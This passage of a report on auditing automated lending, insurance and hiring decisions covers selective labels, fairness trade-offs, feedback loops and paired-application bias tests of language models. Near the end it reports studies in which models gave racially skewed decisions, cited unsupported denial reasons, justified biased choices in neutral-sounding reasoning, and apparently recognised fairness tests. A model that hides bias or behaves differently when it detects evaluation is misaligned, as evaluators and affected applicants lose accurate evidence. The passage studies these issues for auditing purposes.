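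The uncertainty depends on how many such people there are. Suppose a new model would approve 1,000 of the 4,000 people whom loan officers refused. With the earlier figures of $1,000 earned on a good loan and $4,000 lost on a bad one, those approvals would earn $1 million if everyone repaid and lose $4 million if nobody did. D'Amour gives the general formula for the gap between the best and worst cases:

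width = (1 + l) × share of applicants refused by staff but approved by the model.

Here l is the cost of a wrongful denial divided by the cost of a wrongful approval, and the formula gives the width as a multiple of the cost of a wrongful approval. In the example, l is 0.25, the share is 10%, and a wrongful approval costs $4,000, so the width is 0.125 × $4,000, or $500 per applicant. Over 10,000 applicants that comes to $5 million, which matches the range from a $1 million gain to a $4 million loss. More past loans from the same officers would not narrow this range.

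A randomised trial can reveal more than past data. D'Amour explains a result by Ben-Michael and colleagues that uses one to compare human decisions made with and without AI advice. Suppose the lender randomly assigns 5,000 applicants to officers who see a model's advice and 5,000 to officers who do not. The advised officers approve 3,200 people, of whom 2,900 repay, and the others approve 3,000, of whom 2,700 repay. Random assignment makes the number of creditworthy people about the same in both groups, so the advised officers must have wrongly denied about 200 fewer people, even though nobody knows how many either group wrongly denied in total. Both groups approved the same number of people who defaulted, 300, so the advice helped. Such a trial narrows the bounds on the model's score when it acts alone, but does not give an exact score.

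Natural differences between officers can provide similar evidence if the lender assigns applications at random. Suppose a strict officer approves 60% of applicants and 10% of those default, while a lenient officer approves 80% and 14% of those default. Out of every 100 applicants, the lenient officer makes 20 more loans and has 5.2 more defaults. If the lenient officer would approve everyone the strict one does, 26% of the extra borrowers default. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) tested methods based on this idea by simulating ten loan officers on 10,459 home loans with known outcomes. A method that only bounded a model's error sometimes beat one that tried to calculate it exactly. But comparing officers doesn't help with applicants whom every officer refuses.

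#### Estimating the missing outcomes

Lenders can't observe how refused applicants would have repaid, so they often estimate it, a practice called "reject inference". One method gives more weight to approved borrowers who resemble the refused applicants. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova argue in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) that standard corrections of this sort often fail even when the data contain everything the decision-makers knew. If decision-makers always refuse a certain kind of applicant, the data contain no approved borrowers of that kind to weight more heavily.

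The best test of these methods comes from a lender that approved some applicants at random. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) used data from Monedo, which made small loans in Spain. Borrowers missed payments for at least three consecutive months on 39% of the 39,579 loans that Monedo approved in the usual way, and on 66% of the 1,967 that it approved at random.

Those two figures give a rough estimate of wrongful denials. Monedo historically accepted between 20% and 40% of applicants. If it accepted 30 out of every 100, about 18 of those 30 would repay. Based on the random sample, 34 of the 100 would repay, so the other 16 must be among the 70 it refused. This suggests that the company turned away nearly half of the people who would have repaid. Most of its refusals were still correct, and lending to all 70 when only 16 would repay would be ruinous. A lender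 with a sensible cut-off can have a high wrongful-denial rate if it cannot tell good applicants from bad ones.

Tests on approved loans were a poor guide to how Monedo's models would perform on all applicants. One common measure, the AUC, is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen good borrower. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. Estimates based on approved loans typically differed from the true AUC for all applicants by 0.12. Giving more weight to borrowers who resembled rejected applicants did not make the estimates more accurate overall.

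Kozodoi and colleagues reduced the typical error to 0.01 by including the refused applicants in the test. Their method takes each refused applicant's default probability from an existing scoring model, uses it to draw a simulated outcome at random, and measures the new model's performance on all applicants. It repeats this many times and averages the results. The method worked well at Monedo, but it relies on the old model's risk estimates for refused applicants. If that model overestimated the risk of one group, the simulated outcomes would include too many defaults for that group, and an auditor could wrongly conclude that the denials were justified.

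#### What random approvals cost

The most direct remedy is to approve a random sample of applicants who would otherwise be refused. In the example with 4,000 refusals, approving 200 at random would let the lender estimate the share who would have repaid to within about seven percentage points. If 80% of the 200 repaid, the lender would break even, earning $160,000 on those loans and losing $160,000 on the rest. If half repaid, it would lose $300,000. The experiment therefore costs least when the lender has been refusing many good borrowers, which is also when it has the most to learn.

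Some evidence suggests that modest experimentation can be inexpensive. In *JUBILEE* (2026), a simulation of debt collection, choosing 8% of actions at random lowered the expected score by about 0.5%, or roughly $1.50 per decision. The cost is likely to be higher for lenders, because a bad loan can lose the whole principal. Borrowers can also be hurt, since random approvals may give loans to people who are likely to default, as *Algorithmic Censoring in Dynamic Learning Systems* (2023) points out. A lender could limit the damage by starting with small loans and applicants just below the cut-off, but it would then learn little about applicants furthest below it.

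Approving some health insurance claims at random would not by itself show which patients needed treatment, because a patient who recovers after treatment might have recovered without it. Expert judgement may be the best substitute for this missing evidence. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) applies this approach to predicting neurological outcomes, using ordinary accuracy measures where the outcome is certain and expert estimates where treatment decisions hid what would have happened. The estimates are imperfect, but an auditor can check the system's predictions against them.

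Rejected decisions are easier to evaluate in trading. *Post-Rejection Follow-up Sampling* (2026), a study of cryptocurrency trading, notes that the market price keeps moving after a system rejects a trade, so a firm can record the later prices. The firm still has to estimate how much its own order would have moved the price.

### Conflicting fairness criteria

Both sides in the dispute over COMPAS had their figures right. Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as their White counterparts to receive a high-risk rating. But Northpointe, the developer, could show that high-risk defendants reoffended at about the same rate in both groups, a criterion called predictive parity. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) confirmed both findings using records for 3,696 Black and 2,454 White defendants in Broward County, Florida.

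They could hardly both have been satisfied. In these data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of White defendants reoffended within two years. Chouldechova shows how this difference, called a difference in base rates, affects the errors. Let p be the share of a group that reoffends and FNR the share of reoffenders whom the tool misses. Correct high-risk ratings then make up p(1 − FNR) of the group. Let PPV be the share of high-risk ratings that are correct. For every correct rating there are (1 − PPV)/PPV incorrect ones. Dividing the incorrect ratings by the share of people who do not reoffend gives the false-positive rate:

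FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

Suppose that, in both groups, 65% of the tool's high-risk ratings are correct and the tool misses 35% of reoffenders. If 51% of one group and 39% of the other reoffend, the false-positive rates must be 36% and 22%. Even with records on another million defendants, these rates could be equal only if the groups differed in the share of high-risk ratings that are correct or the share of reoffenders missed.

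*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a similar result for scores without a cut-off. It shows that three conditions can all hold only if the groups have equal base rates or prediction is perfect. The first is that scores are calibrated, so that among people in either group with a score of 70%, about 70% reoffend. The second is that reoffenders have the same average score in both groups, and the third is that people who do not reoffend also have the same average score in both groups.

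The COMPAS base rates show why. Call the two shared averages x for reoffenders and y for everyone else. Calibration makes each group's overall average score equal to its base rate, so

0.51x + 0.49y = 0.51 and 0.39x + 0.61y = 0.39.

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives x − y = 1. Since scores run from 0 to 1, every reoffender must have a score of 1 and everyone else a score of 0. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that approximately satisfying the conditions requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction. The theorem applies to scores from both human judges and algorithms.

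The same arithmetic applies to lenders. In the earlier example, 20% of group A and 40% of group B would default. Suppose a lender using a new model refuses 80% of the would-be defaulters in each group, and 75% of the applicants it refuses in each group would have defaulted. The wrongful-denial rate, which is the share of good borrowers refused, would then be 6.7% in group A and 17.8% in group B. The lender would pass an audit that checked whether refusals were equally justified in both groups, but would probably fail one that compared wrongful-denial rates.

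The choice between these criteria depends on whose interests the audit is supposed to protect. *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* (2022) suggests that predictive parity tends to matter more to the decision-maker, and equal error rates more to applicants. For example, a lender wants to know what a score implies about repayment, while a creditworthy applicant wants to know the chance of refusal. Chouldechova illustrates the effect of unequal error rates on individuals with a simple sentencing rule. If defendants rated high-risk receive 12 months and others receive 2, the average difference in sentence between Black and White defendants who would not reoffend is ten months multiplied by the gap in false-positive rates. With the illustrative rates above, Black defendants in this group would serve about 1.4 months more on average.

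No remedy removes the conflict between fairness criteria, but an auditor can choose the main criterion in advance, decide how large a gap to tolerate, and report the other measures, which would show what was given up. More accurate predictors can reduce the conflict, because fewer errors leave less room for the error rates to differ. Separate cut-offs for each group can equalise one error rate, but they treat people with the same estimated risk differently and may lead to a claim of disparate treatment.

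Better data could also change the base rates. COMPAS studies generally count new arrests or charges, and police may be more likely to catch offenders in one group than another. If so, part of the gap between 51% and 39% comes from using arrests or charges as a proxy for reoffending. Correcting for this might reduce the conflict, but the theorem would still apply to any remaining difference.

### Feedback

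In performative prediction, a term that Perdomo and colleagues introduced in 2020, using a model changes the outcomes it is meant to predict. Suppose a lender charges everyone the same interest rate and 5% of borrowers default. Its developers build a model that correctly predicts a 5% risk. The lender then adds a surcharge based on predicted risk, and the higher payments push more borrowers into default. If m is the predicted default rate, the actual rate becomes

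d = 5% + 0.5m.

When the model predicts a 5% default rate, the actual rate rises to 7.5%. The developers retrain the model on the new loans, and it now predicts 7.5%. The lender raises the surcharge, and the actual rate rises to 8.75%. After several more rounds, the predicted and actual rates both settle at 10%, because 5% + 0.5 × 10% = 10%.

The model at 10% is performatively stable, meaning it is the best fit to the data its own use produces. Let D(θ) be the distribution of data after a lender releases a model with settings θ. A stable model has settings θ* that give the lowest average error on D(θ*), so retraining it on that data changes nothing. The model at 10% would do very well in a standard evaluation on recent loans, even though half of the defaults would not have happened without the surcharge.

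Stability does not even guarantee the lowest prediction error. If the lender had kept predicting 5%, the default rate would have stayed at 7.5% and the average squared error would have been 0.070, compared with 0.090 at the stable point. Developers who retrain on each new batch of loans would lose this lower error, because they would see more defaults than predicted and raise the prediction. The predictions settle in this example only because each extra percentage point of predicted risk adds half a point to the default rate. If it added more than one point, predictions and defaults would both keep rising with each retraining.

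Records from before the release cannot show how a surcharge affects defaults, because no borrower in them paid one. The lender could vary the interest rate at random for a small share of borrowers and measure how defaults respond. *Bridging Predictions and Interventions* (Raji, Liu and colleagues, 2026) recommends that organisations predict the outcome under each decision they could make. For a lender, this means estimating a borrower's default risk at each possible interest rate instead of giving the borrower a single risk estimate. Simulation can help the lender explore possible feedback loops, but the results depend on how the developers assume borrowers will behave.

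Feedback can also stop a lender from discovering its mistakes. Suppose a lender makes 20 loans in a new district and will stop lending there if at least five default. Even if the district's true default rate is 15%, which would make lending profitable on the earlier assumptions, there is a 17% chance that five or more will default. The lender will then withdraw and collect no further data. If it instead underestimates the default rate, it tends to correct the error, because it keeps making loans and sees the losses. *Algorithmic Censoring in Dynamic Learning Systems* describes how a group can drop out of a model's training data this way, and shows in simulation that random approvals can bring it back.

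Past decisions can distort data even when everyone's outcome is recorded. Raji and colleagues use the term "zombie predictions" for forecasts that overestimate risk because they rely on data from before the organisation made a change that reduced it. For example, a lender that now sends payment reminders may refuse people because of predicted defaults that the reminders would prevent.

### Errors shared by several firms

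An applicant wrongly refused by one lender can usually try another, so the harm depends partly on whether lenders make the same mistakes. Suppose a creditworthy person applies to five lenders, each of which wrongly refuses 10% of such applicants. The chance that all five refuse is one in 100,000 (0.1⁵) if their errors are independent, but one in ten if they all use the same model, data and cut-off.

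If 100,000 creditworthy people each applied to five lenders, and each lender wrongly denied 10% of them, there would be about 50,000 wrongful denials whether the lenders made independent errors or used a common model. With independent errors, 41% of the applicants would be denied at least once, but only about one person would be denied by all five lenders. That number would rise to 10,000 with a common model. Each lender would measure the same 10% wrongful-denial rate in its own test either way.

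Real lenders probably fall somewhere in between. Suppose 5% of creditworthy applicants have a mistake in a credit file that all five lenders use, and every lender refuses them. To keep each lender's overall rate at 10%, assume the lenders also make independent errors about the other 95%, at a rate of 5.3%. In general, if a share s of good applicants has the common problem and each lender wrongly refuses the rest at a rate r, then

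chance of refusal by all n lenders = s + (1 − s) × rⁿ.

With five lenders, the chance of being shut out by all of them is almost exactly 5%. That is 5,000 times as high as it would be if the lenders' errors were independent, even though only half of each lender's errors have a common cause. Hiring different software vendors would therefore not solve the problem if the vendors all relied on the same faulty records.

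Firms can also share errors by choosing the same label. A Society of Actuaries review cited by Obermeyer and colleagues evaluated ten widely used health-risk algorithms by how well they predicted cost. A hospital that switched from one to another might well have kept overlooking many of the same patients. Similarly, because naviHealth served both UnitedHealth and Humana, a patient who moved between those insurers could encounter the same nH Predict projection again.

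The calculation gives the possible range, but locating a real market within it requires matching different firms' decisions about the same people. A regulator could ask several lenders to run the same test applications through their systems and count how often they all refuse the same applicant. Test files with known errors in the credit record would help identify the cause. To count wrongful refusals, the regulator would also need repayment outcomes, so it could use past borrowers whose loans are already complete, though this would leave out people whom no lender had ever approved.

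Regulators could more easily decide which firms to compare if suppliers disclosed their customers. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (Raman, Shen and colleagues, 2025) recommends that suppliers of general-purpose models reveal whom they serve, or at least give outside researchers enough information to study the effects. In lending, suppliers of credit data and scoring software would need to disclose their customers too. An auditor working for one lender could then report that its competitors depend on the same supplier, even without access to the competitors' decisions.

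## Paired-application experiments on language models

Paired tests compare the decisions on two applications that differ in one feature. They need no repayment records, so selective labels are not an obstacle. Researchers now use the method on large language models, programs trained on huge amounts of text to answer written instructions, called prompts. Some of these experiments found large racial gaps in simulated loan and insurance decisions, while others found no gap or a gap in the opposite direction.

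### From job applications to prompts

Social scientists developed the paired test to measure discrimination by people. In one version, researchers sent trained testers, matched as closely as possible, to apply for the same job or home. Critics objected that two real people always differ in ways an employer might notice.

Written applications avoid that problem. In 2004 Bertrand and Mullainathan reported an experiment in which they answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with fictitious résumés. Those with distinctively White names received 50% more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names. Kline, Rose and Walters later sent about 83,000 applications to 108 large US companies and found a gap of 1.6 percentage points, according to Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*

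A model is easier to test than an employer, who might become suspicious on receiving the same résumé under two names. An examiner can give a model the same file under each name in separate sessions, so the second answer cannot depend on the first. Names are an imperfect signal of race because they can also suggest social class. A single name may also have associations of its own, so examiners should use several names for each group.

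### Counting the decisions that change

Suppose an examiner gives a model 1,000 pairs of loan applications. The model denies both versions in 300 pairs and approves both in 490. In 150 pairs it denies only version A, and in 60 it denies only version B. The denial rate is therefore 45% for version A and 36% for version B, a gap of 9 points.

McNemar's test measures how easily chance could produce such an uneven split. If the changed feature had no effect, each of the 210 pairs with different decisions would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss, and about 105 would fall on each side. Let b be the number of pairs in which the model denies only version A, and c the number in which it denies only version B. The test statistic is

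(b − c)² / (b + c) = 90² / 210 ≈ 38.6.

Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 only about 5% of the time, so 38.6 is very strong evidence of a real difference.

The statistic does not measure how large the difference is. If the same 210 pairs came from a test of 10,000, the gap would be only 0.9 points, but the statistic would still be 38.6. The gap can also be small when many decisions change. In the study by Gao and colleagues, GPT-oss-120b gave different answers for two job candidates who differed only in name in 2,803 of 24,024 pairs (about one in nine). Of these changes, 1,382 favoured the White name and 1,421 the Black name, so they almost cancelled out.

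Some of the differences in decisions between paired applications may be noise, because language models can give different answers to identical prompts. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) cites an earlier experiment in which a clinical model changed its action in 8.7% of repeated runs of the same prompt. An examiner should include some identical pairs. If the decision changes in 8% of those and in 10% of the pairs with different names, most of the changes in the pairs with different names are probably noise.

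Random changes in the model's decisions should favor each side about equally often, so they do not create a gap, but they make a small one harder to detect. If decisions differ in 10% of pairs, an examiner needs about 2,000 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting a 2-percentage-point gap, and about 8,000 for a 1-point gap.

### Mortgage applications in two neighbourhoods

*Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) started with real mortgage applications that US lenders had denied. Each came from a census tract (a small statistical area) where at least half the residents were Black, at least half were Hispanic, or at least 30% were Asian. The researchers paired each application with a copy set in a mostly White tract of similar income in the same metropolitan area. The applicant's income, debts, loan amount and loan-to-value ratio (the size of the loan relative to the price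 of the home) stayed the same.

This produced 8,373 pairs from California, Texas, New York, Georgia and Illinois. The researchers tested them on four open models, each small enough to run on a single graphics processor. Each model had to approve or deny the loan and choose its reasons for any denial from nine standard codes. The researchers used four different prompts, for a total of 267,936 evaluations.

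Under the basic prompt, three of the four models denied the minority-tract version significantly more often in most combinations of state and racial group. The largest gap was 20.6 points, in New York, where Llama-3.1-8B denied 54.7% of applications from Hispanic tracts and 34.0% of the same applications when they came from White tracts. The table shows the average gap in percentage points under each prompt.

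| Prompt | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-Open-Finance-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic prompt | 12.0 | 8.8 | 4.1 | 0.6 |
| Told to follow fair-lending law | 10.3 | 9.2 | 6.8 | 0.7 |
| Told to ignore the neighbourhood | 5.6 | 8.2 | 4.6 | 0.1 |
| Told to act as a fair-lending examiner | 14.1 | 9.7 | 3.8 | 1.8 |

These averages weight all 15 combinations of state and group equally, although one has 44 pairs and another has 1,690. Weighting each combination by its number of pairs lowers the first figure for Llama-3.1-8B from 12.0 to about 10.4.

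Mistral-7B had almost no gap in its decisions, but it gave more reasons for denying applicants in minority tracts. For the 78 applications from Hispanic tracts in New York that it denied in both versions, it gave an average of 3.47 reasons in the minority-tract version and 2.56 in the White-tract version. It chose "Other" in 51% of the minority-tract versions (about 40) and 8% of the White-tract versions (about 6). Unlike "insufficient cash," "Other" doesn't tell applicants what to fix or dispute.

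Some of the reasons the models gave had no basis in the application. In seven of the 15 combinations, Llama-Open-Finance-8B cited credit history more often in minority tracts, even though the prompt contained no credit information. All four models also gave quite different reasons from the real lenders. Agarwal and colleagues measured the overlap by dividing the number of reasons on both lists by the number on either. If a lender cited only debt and a model cited debt, collateral and "Other", the score would be one third. The average scores ranged from 0.21 to 0.40. Comparing only approval rates would not reveal the unsupported reasons or the differences from lenders.

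### Limits of the mortgage experiment

The prompt stated the percentage of minority residents in the tract, which is a much more direct signal than most proxy variables, such as a postcode, from which a model would have to infer who lives there. The experiment shows that these models respond to an explicit statement about the race of an applicant's neighbours, but they might not respond the same way to an ordinary address. The two versions could also differ slightly in tract income. A third version that changed only the income figure would show how much the income difference contributed to the gap.

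Lenders had denied every application in the sample, so the gap probably doesn't apply to all borrowers. A strong applicant may get approval in either neighbourhood. In 2023 lenders denied 16.6% of Black applicants for the most common type of home-purchase loan. If a model had a 12-point gap among these denied applicants and no gap among the rest, the overall gap would be about 2 points (0.166 × 12). The real overall gap could be larger, because nobody tested the applications that lenders approved.

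The sample also makes it hard to tell which decision was wrong. When a model denied the minority-tract version, it agreed with the real lender, so the models may have been too lenient towards White tracts rather than too strict with minority ones. A version with no neighbourhood information would help distinguish these explanations. Every original application also came from a minority tract, so the researchers could not check whether moving an application from a White tract to a minority tract has the same effect.

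The prompts left out credit scores, savings and employment history because the public records do not contain them. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have relied more on the neighbourhood because the prompts contained so little other information.

### Stated race, names and universities

Earlier mortgage experiments stated the applicant's race. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs* (Bowen, Stein and colleagues, 2024) took 1,000 real applications and created versions that varied the applicant's race (Black or White) and credit score (640, 715 or 790). OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo recommended approval 8.5 percentage points less often for Black applicants than for White applicants, and suggested interest rates 0.35 percentage points higher.

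The gaps shrank when the researchers removed the line stating race. When they used distinctively Black or White names instead, the approval gap was 1.3 points and the interest gap was 0.10 points. When they varied only the applicant's city, choosing those with the largest and smallest Black populations in each state, the interest gap was 0.06 points and the approval gap was not statistically significant. City is a weak signal of race, though, because the two cities' Black population shares differed by less than five points in 12 states.

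Lenders rarely give an underwriting system an applicant's race, so the 8.5-point gap is closer to a worst case than a forecast. For comparison, *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* found that applicants' observable risk explains most of the racial gap in denials by real lenders. Risk factors that the researchers could not directly observe explain at least some of the remaining 1 to 2 points.

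Bowen and colleagues also ran a version without any racial information, a control that the neighbourhood experiment lacked. Compared with that version, applicants identified as White or Asian got modestly better results, while those identified as Black or Hispanic got worse ones.

An examiner could easily overlook some of the differences between models in this study. Claude 3 Opus, made by Anthropic, answered nearly all the prompts about White applicants but only 74% of those about Black applicants. An examiner who drops unanswered prompts from the analysis will not see that some people's applications went unprocessed. The smaller of two Llama 3 models approved everyone, so it had no approval gap, but like the other seven models, it suggested higher interest rates for Black applicants.

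In slides on the same project, Bowen, Price and colleagues (2026) compared the model's suggestions with the later performance of 1,000 real loans. They found no significant racial difference in missed payments that might justify higher rates for Black borrowers. After they adjusted for credit score, debt and loan-to-value ratio, the model's rates for Black borrowers were 0.43 points higher when the prompt stated race. Without race in the prompt, the difference was 0.06 points and not statistically significant.

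In *Social Group Bias in AI Finance*, Cook and Kazinnik (2025) tested whether more financial information would reduce the gap. They gave five open models 197 simulated mortgage applicants, first with only a credit score and then with income, debts and other details. They either stated the applicant's race or signalled it by university, using Howard, a historically Black university, and Brigham Young, whose students are mostly members of the Mormon church. The table shows, in hundredths of a percentage point, how much more interest the models charged Black applicants or Howard graduates.

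| Model | Race stated, credit score only | Race stated, fuller profile | University, credit score only | University, fuller profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59 | 5 | 42 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 13 | 32 | 1 | 16 |
| Mistral v0.3 | 20 | 14 | 27 | 1 |
| Command R | −97 | 23 | −13 | 12 |
| Command R+ | 10 | 16 | 24 | 12 |

More information usually narrowed the racial gap, but the gap for Llama 3.1 70B grew under both signals, and Command R went from favouring Black applicants to charging them more. A lender therefore can't assume that a gap found with a short file will disappear with a complete one. The university comparison also changes more than race, because a degree from Brigham Young suggests a particular religion.

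### Telling a model not to discriminate

When Bowen and colleagues added "You should use no bias in making this decision" to the prompt before each question, GPT-4 Turbo's approval gap disappeared and its interest gap fell from 0.35 to 0.14 points. A reminder to comply with fair-lending laws was less effective, removing about 70% of the approval gap and 30% of the interest gap.

Instructions reduced the gap much less reliably in the neighbourhood experiment. Telling Llama-3.1-8B to ignore the neighbourhood cut its average gap by more than half, but telling it to act as a fair-lending examiner made the gap larger. Reminding Qwen2.5-7B of the law increased its gap from 4.1 to 6.8 points and led it to give vaguer reasons for denials. Among applications from Black tracts in Illinois that Qwen denied in both versions, it gave "Other" as the reason for 68% of the minority-tract versions and 42%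 of the White-tract versions.

Several differences between the studies could explain the different outcomes. GPT-4 Turbo is a more capable model, and its prompt contained an explicit racial label that it could easily disregard. Bowen and colleagues put their instruction right next to the question, while Agarwal and colleagues put theirs in a separate opening message and used a different message format from the one Llama-3.1, Mistral and Qwen were trained on. Agarwal and colleagues note that this may have changed how much weight the models gave the instruction.

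Instructions not to discriminate can work in a simple test but fail in a more realistic one. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave models résumés along with such instructions and found little bias. When they added details such as a company's name, a description of its culture and a rule to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, favouring Black over White candidates and women over men. Models that wrote out their reasoning justified their decisions in neutral-sounding terms, so reading that reasoning would not have exposed the bias.

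Karvonen and Marks reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points by altering the parts of a model's internal calculations associated with race and gender. Cook and Kazinnik used a related method to cut racial gaps in loan terms by a third on average. They warn that instructions in a prompt may mask bias without removing it. Both methods require access to the model's internal calculations, which a lender renting a commercial model usually lacks. Such a lender can still test the exact prompt it plans to use and repeat the test whenever the prompt or model changes.

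### Prior authorization for tongue surgery

In *Disparities in AI-Based Prior Authorization for Head and Neck Reconstruction*, Wu, Shanmugam and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the role of a medical reviewer at an insurance company. Every simulated patient had the same stage of tongue cancer and needed surgery. The model had to choose between rebuilding the tongue with a free flap, in which surgeons transplant tissue with its own blood supply from the forearm, and using a skin graft, which is simpler and cheaper. "Approval" in this study means approval of the free flap, so no patient was left without treatment.

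The model approved the free flap for 60% of 30-year-old White men and 30% of 30-year-old Black men. With 100 runs for each profile, the margin of error on that 30-point gap is about 13 points, so chance does not plausibly explain it. But the researchers had deliberately left out the size and depth of the tumour, which surgeons use to choose between the operations. Neither choice was clearly wrong, and the model had little except demographic information to tell patients apart.

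The order of the racial groups changed when the prompt gave the patient's socioeconomic status instead of sex. The table shows the percentage of runs in which the model approved the free flap for 30-year-old patients.

| Race or ethnicity | Man | Woman | High status | Low status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 73% | 71% | 40% | 45% |
| Black | 30% | 36% | 57% | 44% |
| Hispanic | 36% | 37% | 34% | 38% |
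| White | 60% | 54% | 24% | 39% |

In the paper's table, Black patients had the highest approval rate among high-status patients and White patients the lowest. The text instead describes high-status Asian patients as significantly more likely than the other groups to get approval. If the table is correct, the model had no consistent preference for White patients, and a small change in the prompt reversed the gap.

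The number of runs is also hard to reconcile with the description of the experiment. Wu and colleagues report 19,900 runs, with 100 for each patient profile, but the table in their paper lists only 38 profiles, which would take 3,800 runs. The reported total would match 100 runs for each of the 199 possible pairs of patients within the study's four sets. The model may therefore have compared two patients at a time, although the paper describes each run as presenting one.

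When the researchers added details of the tumour, the approval rate rose to between 99% and 100% for every combination of age, sex and race. This is weak evidence that better clinical information removes bias, because the new prompt also stated that the surgeon preferred the free flap and expected it to give better results, which practically gave the model the answer. A fairer test would have added the tumour measurements without the recommendation. Even with the recommendation, the model approved the free flap for only 60% of illicit drug users, compared with 100% of patients who did not smoke, drink or use drugs. Some of that difference could reflect medical concerns about healing and aftercare.

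In a request to an insurer, a surgeon normally explains why the patient needs a particular operation. The 30-point gap is therefore most relevant to incomplete files, which insurers sometimes use. Cigna, for example, does not mention the patient's chart in its description of its PxDx reviews.

### Results from newer models

The largest gaps in these lending and insurance experiments came from models that were small or released in 2024 or earlier. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on job applications, loan files and emergency-room cases. They combined 12 profiles in each field with 40 names and had the models score applications, make yes-or-no decisions and rank candidates in groups of four. They planned 36 comparisons between groups, of which about two would look significant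 by chance even if names had no effect. None remained significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons.

The experiment could detect a gap of about half a percentage point in yes-or-no hiring decisions. It was less sensitive for rankings. To check the rankings, the researchers added artificial disparities of known size to the emergency-room results. Their analysis recovered a large disparity almost exactly, but could not reliably distinguish the smallest ones from zero. An examiner can use the same check to find out whether a test that found no gap could have detected one.

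Models may also recognise that they are being tested. When four candidates' files differed only in name, the models always ranked them equally. In a separate session, the researchers showed the models the same request and asked them its purpose, and 89% of the answers identified a test of fairness or bias. This fell to 2% when the candidates also differed in quality. The models also ranked candidates equally when only a hobby differed, so the ties don't prove that the models were hiding a racial preference. But an examiner would learn very little from a ranking test whose files differ only in name.

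Young and Matthews likewise found no consistent racial or sex differences when they tested 17 models on pain treatment. In the larger of their two studies, none of the 1,386 comparisons was significant after correction across all the models. The choice of model and settings affected treatment far more than the patient's race did. The same White male patient received the high opioid dose in 6% to 93% of responses. Their first study was too small to rule out gaps of about 20 points in opioid decisions, so it provides only weak reassurance.

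In the hiring study by Gao and colleagues, the only model from 2023, GPT-3.5-turbo, favoured White names by 2.1 percentage points. The 13 later models either had no significant gap or favoured Black names, by up to 3.0 points. A comparison with a single 2023 model is weak evidence of a general change over time, and the 2024 mortgage results are evidence against one.

Llama-3.1-8B had the largest gap in favour of Black names in the hiring study but was also the most likely to penalise minority neighbourhoods in the mortgage experiment. A lender therefore cannot rely on a hiring test to predict how the same model will treat borrowers. The newer models' good results with names also do not rule out gaps when a prompt describes a neighbourhood. Agarwal and colleagues propose testing the most advanced commercial models in this way in future work.

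### Testing the whole decision system

A paired test measures only the effect of the feature the examiner changes. If a model never receives an applicant's race, changing race cannot affect its decision, and the model will pass. Earnest's model, which used school default rates, could have passed such a test, as could the health-cost algorithm that underestimated Black patients' needs. An examiner could change the school instead, but would need data on the racial makeup of each school's applicants to work out the effect on each racial group. A model that wrongly denied everyone would also pass, because both applications in every pair would receive the same decision.

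None of the experiments on language models described here included human reviewers or appeals. Raman and colleagues distinguish disparities in a model's outputs from those that arise when people use the outputs within an organisation, which can be larger or smaller than the first kind. In the earlier example, the model denied 45% of version A and 36% of version B. If reviewers overturned a third of the denials in each version, the rates would fall to 30% and 24%, and the gap would shrink from 9 points to 6. If they overturned a fifth of the denials in version A but a third in version B, the rates would be 36% and 24%, and the gap would grow to 12 points.

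The experiments also cannot show how common this harm is. Bowen and colleagues do not expect lenders to use an off-the-shelf language model directly for underwriting, and Cook and Kazinnik describe their set-up as a worst case. A survey cited by Agarwal and colleagues found that 38% of mortgage lenders used AI in 2024, but that figure includes uses such as sorting documents. To estimate the number of people affected, an examiner would need to know which lenders let a model influence decisions and how often their real applications resemble the test files.

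A lender can learn more about its own system by building the pairs from a representative sample of its applications. It should send both versions through the complete process, using different reviewers who do not know which files are part of the test, and then compare the final decisions, interest rates and reasons for denial. Some pairs should consist of two identical applications, because reviewers can disagree about the same file and a model can give different answers to the same prompt.

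## Replaying past cases and simulating deployment

A replay runs a new decision system on past cases to see what it would have decided. The cases appear in their real proportions, so a replay can show how many people a change would affect. OpenAI has applied the same idea to language models by having an unreleased model reply to real conversations. Neither method captures how people respond to new decisions, so some researchers simulate applicants or customers.

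### Replaying last year's loan applications

Lenders already replay past applications when they replace a scoring model. *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models in Consumer Credit Underwriting* (2026), which the non-profit research centre FinRegLab wrote with a working group of banks, describes how lenders validate a new model on applications from a later period than its training data. Some also run a "swapset" analysis, which compares the kinds of people the new and current models would approve or reject.

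Suppose a lender reruns last year's 10,000 applications under new rules.

| | Group A | Group B | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | 8,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Approved under the old rules | 5,200 (65%) | 800 (40%) | 6,000 (60%) |
| Approved only under the old rules | 500 | 200 | 700 |
| Approved only under the new rules | 720 | 80 | 800 |
| Approved under the new rules | 5,420 (68%) | 680 (34%) | 6,100 (61%) |

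The overall approval rate rises by one percentage point, but group B's rate falls by six. The ratio between the groups' approval rates drops from 62% to 50%.

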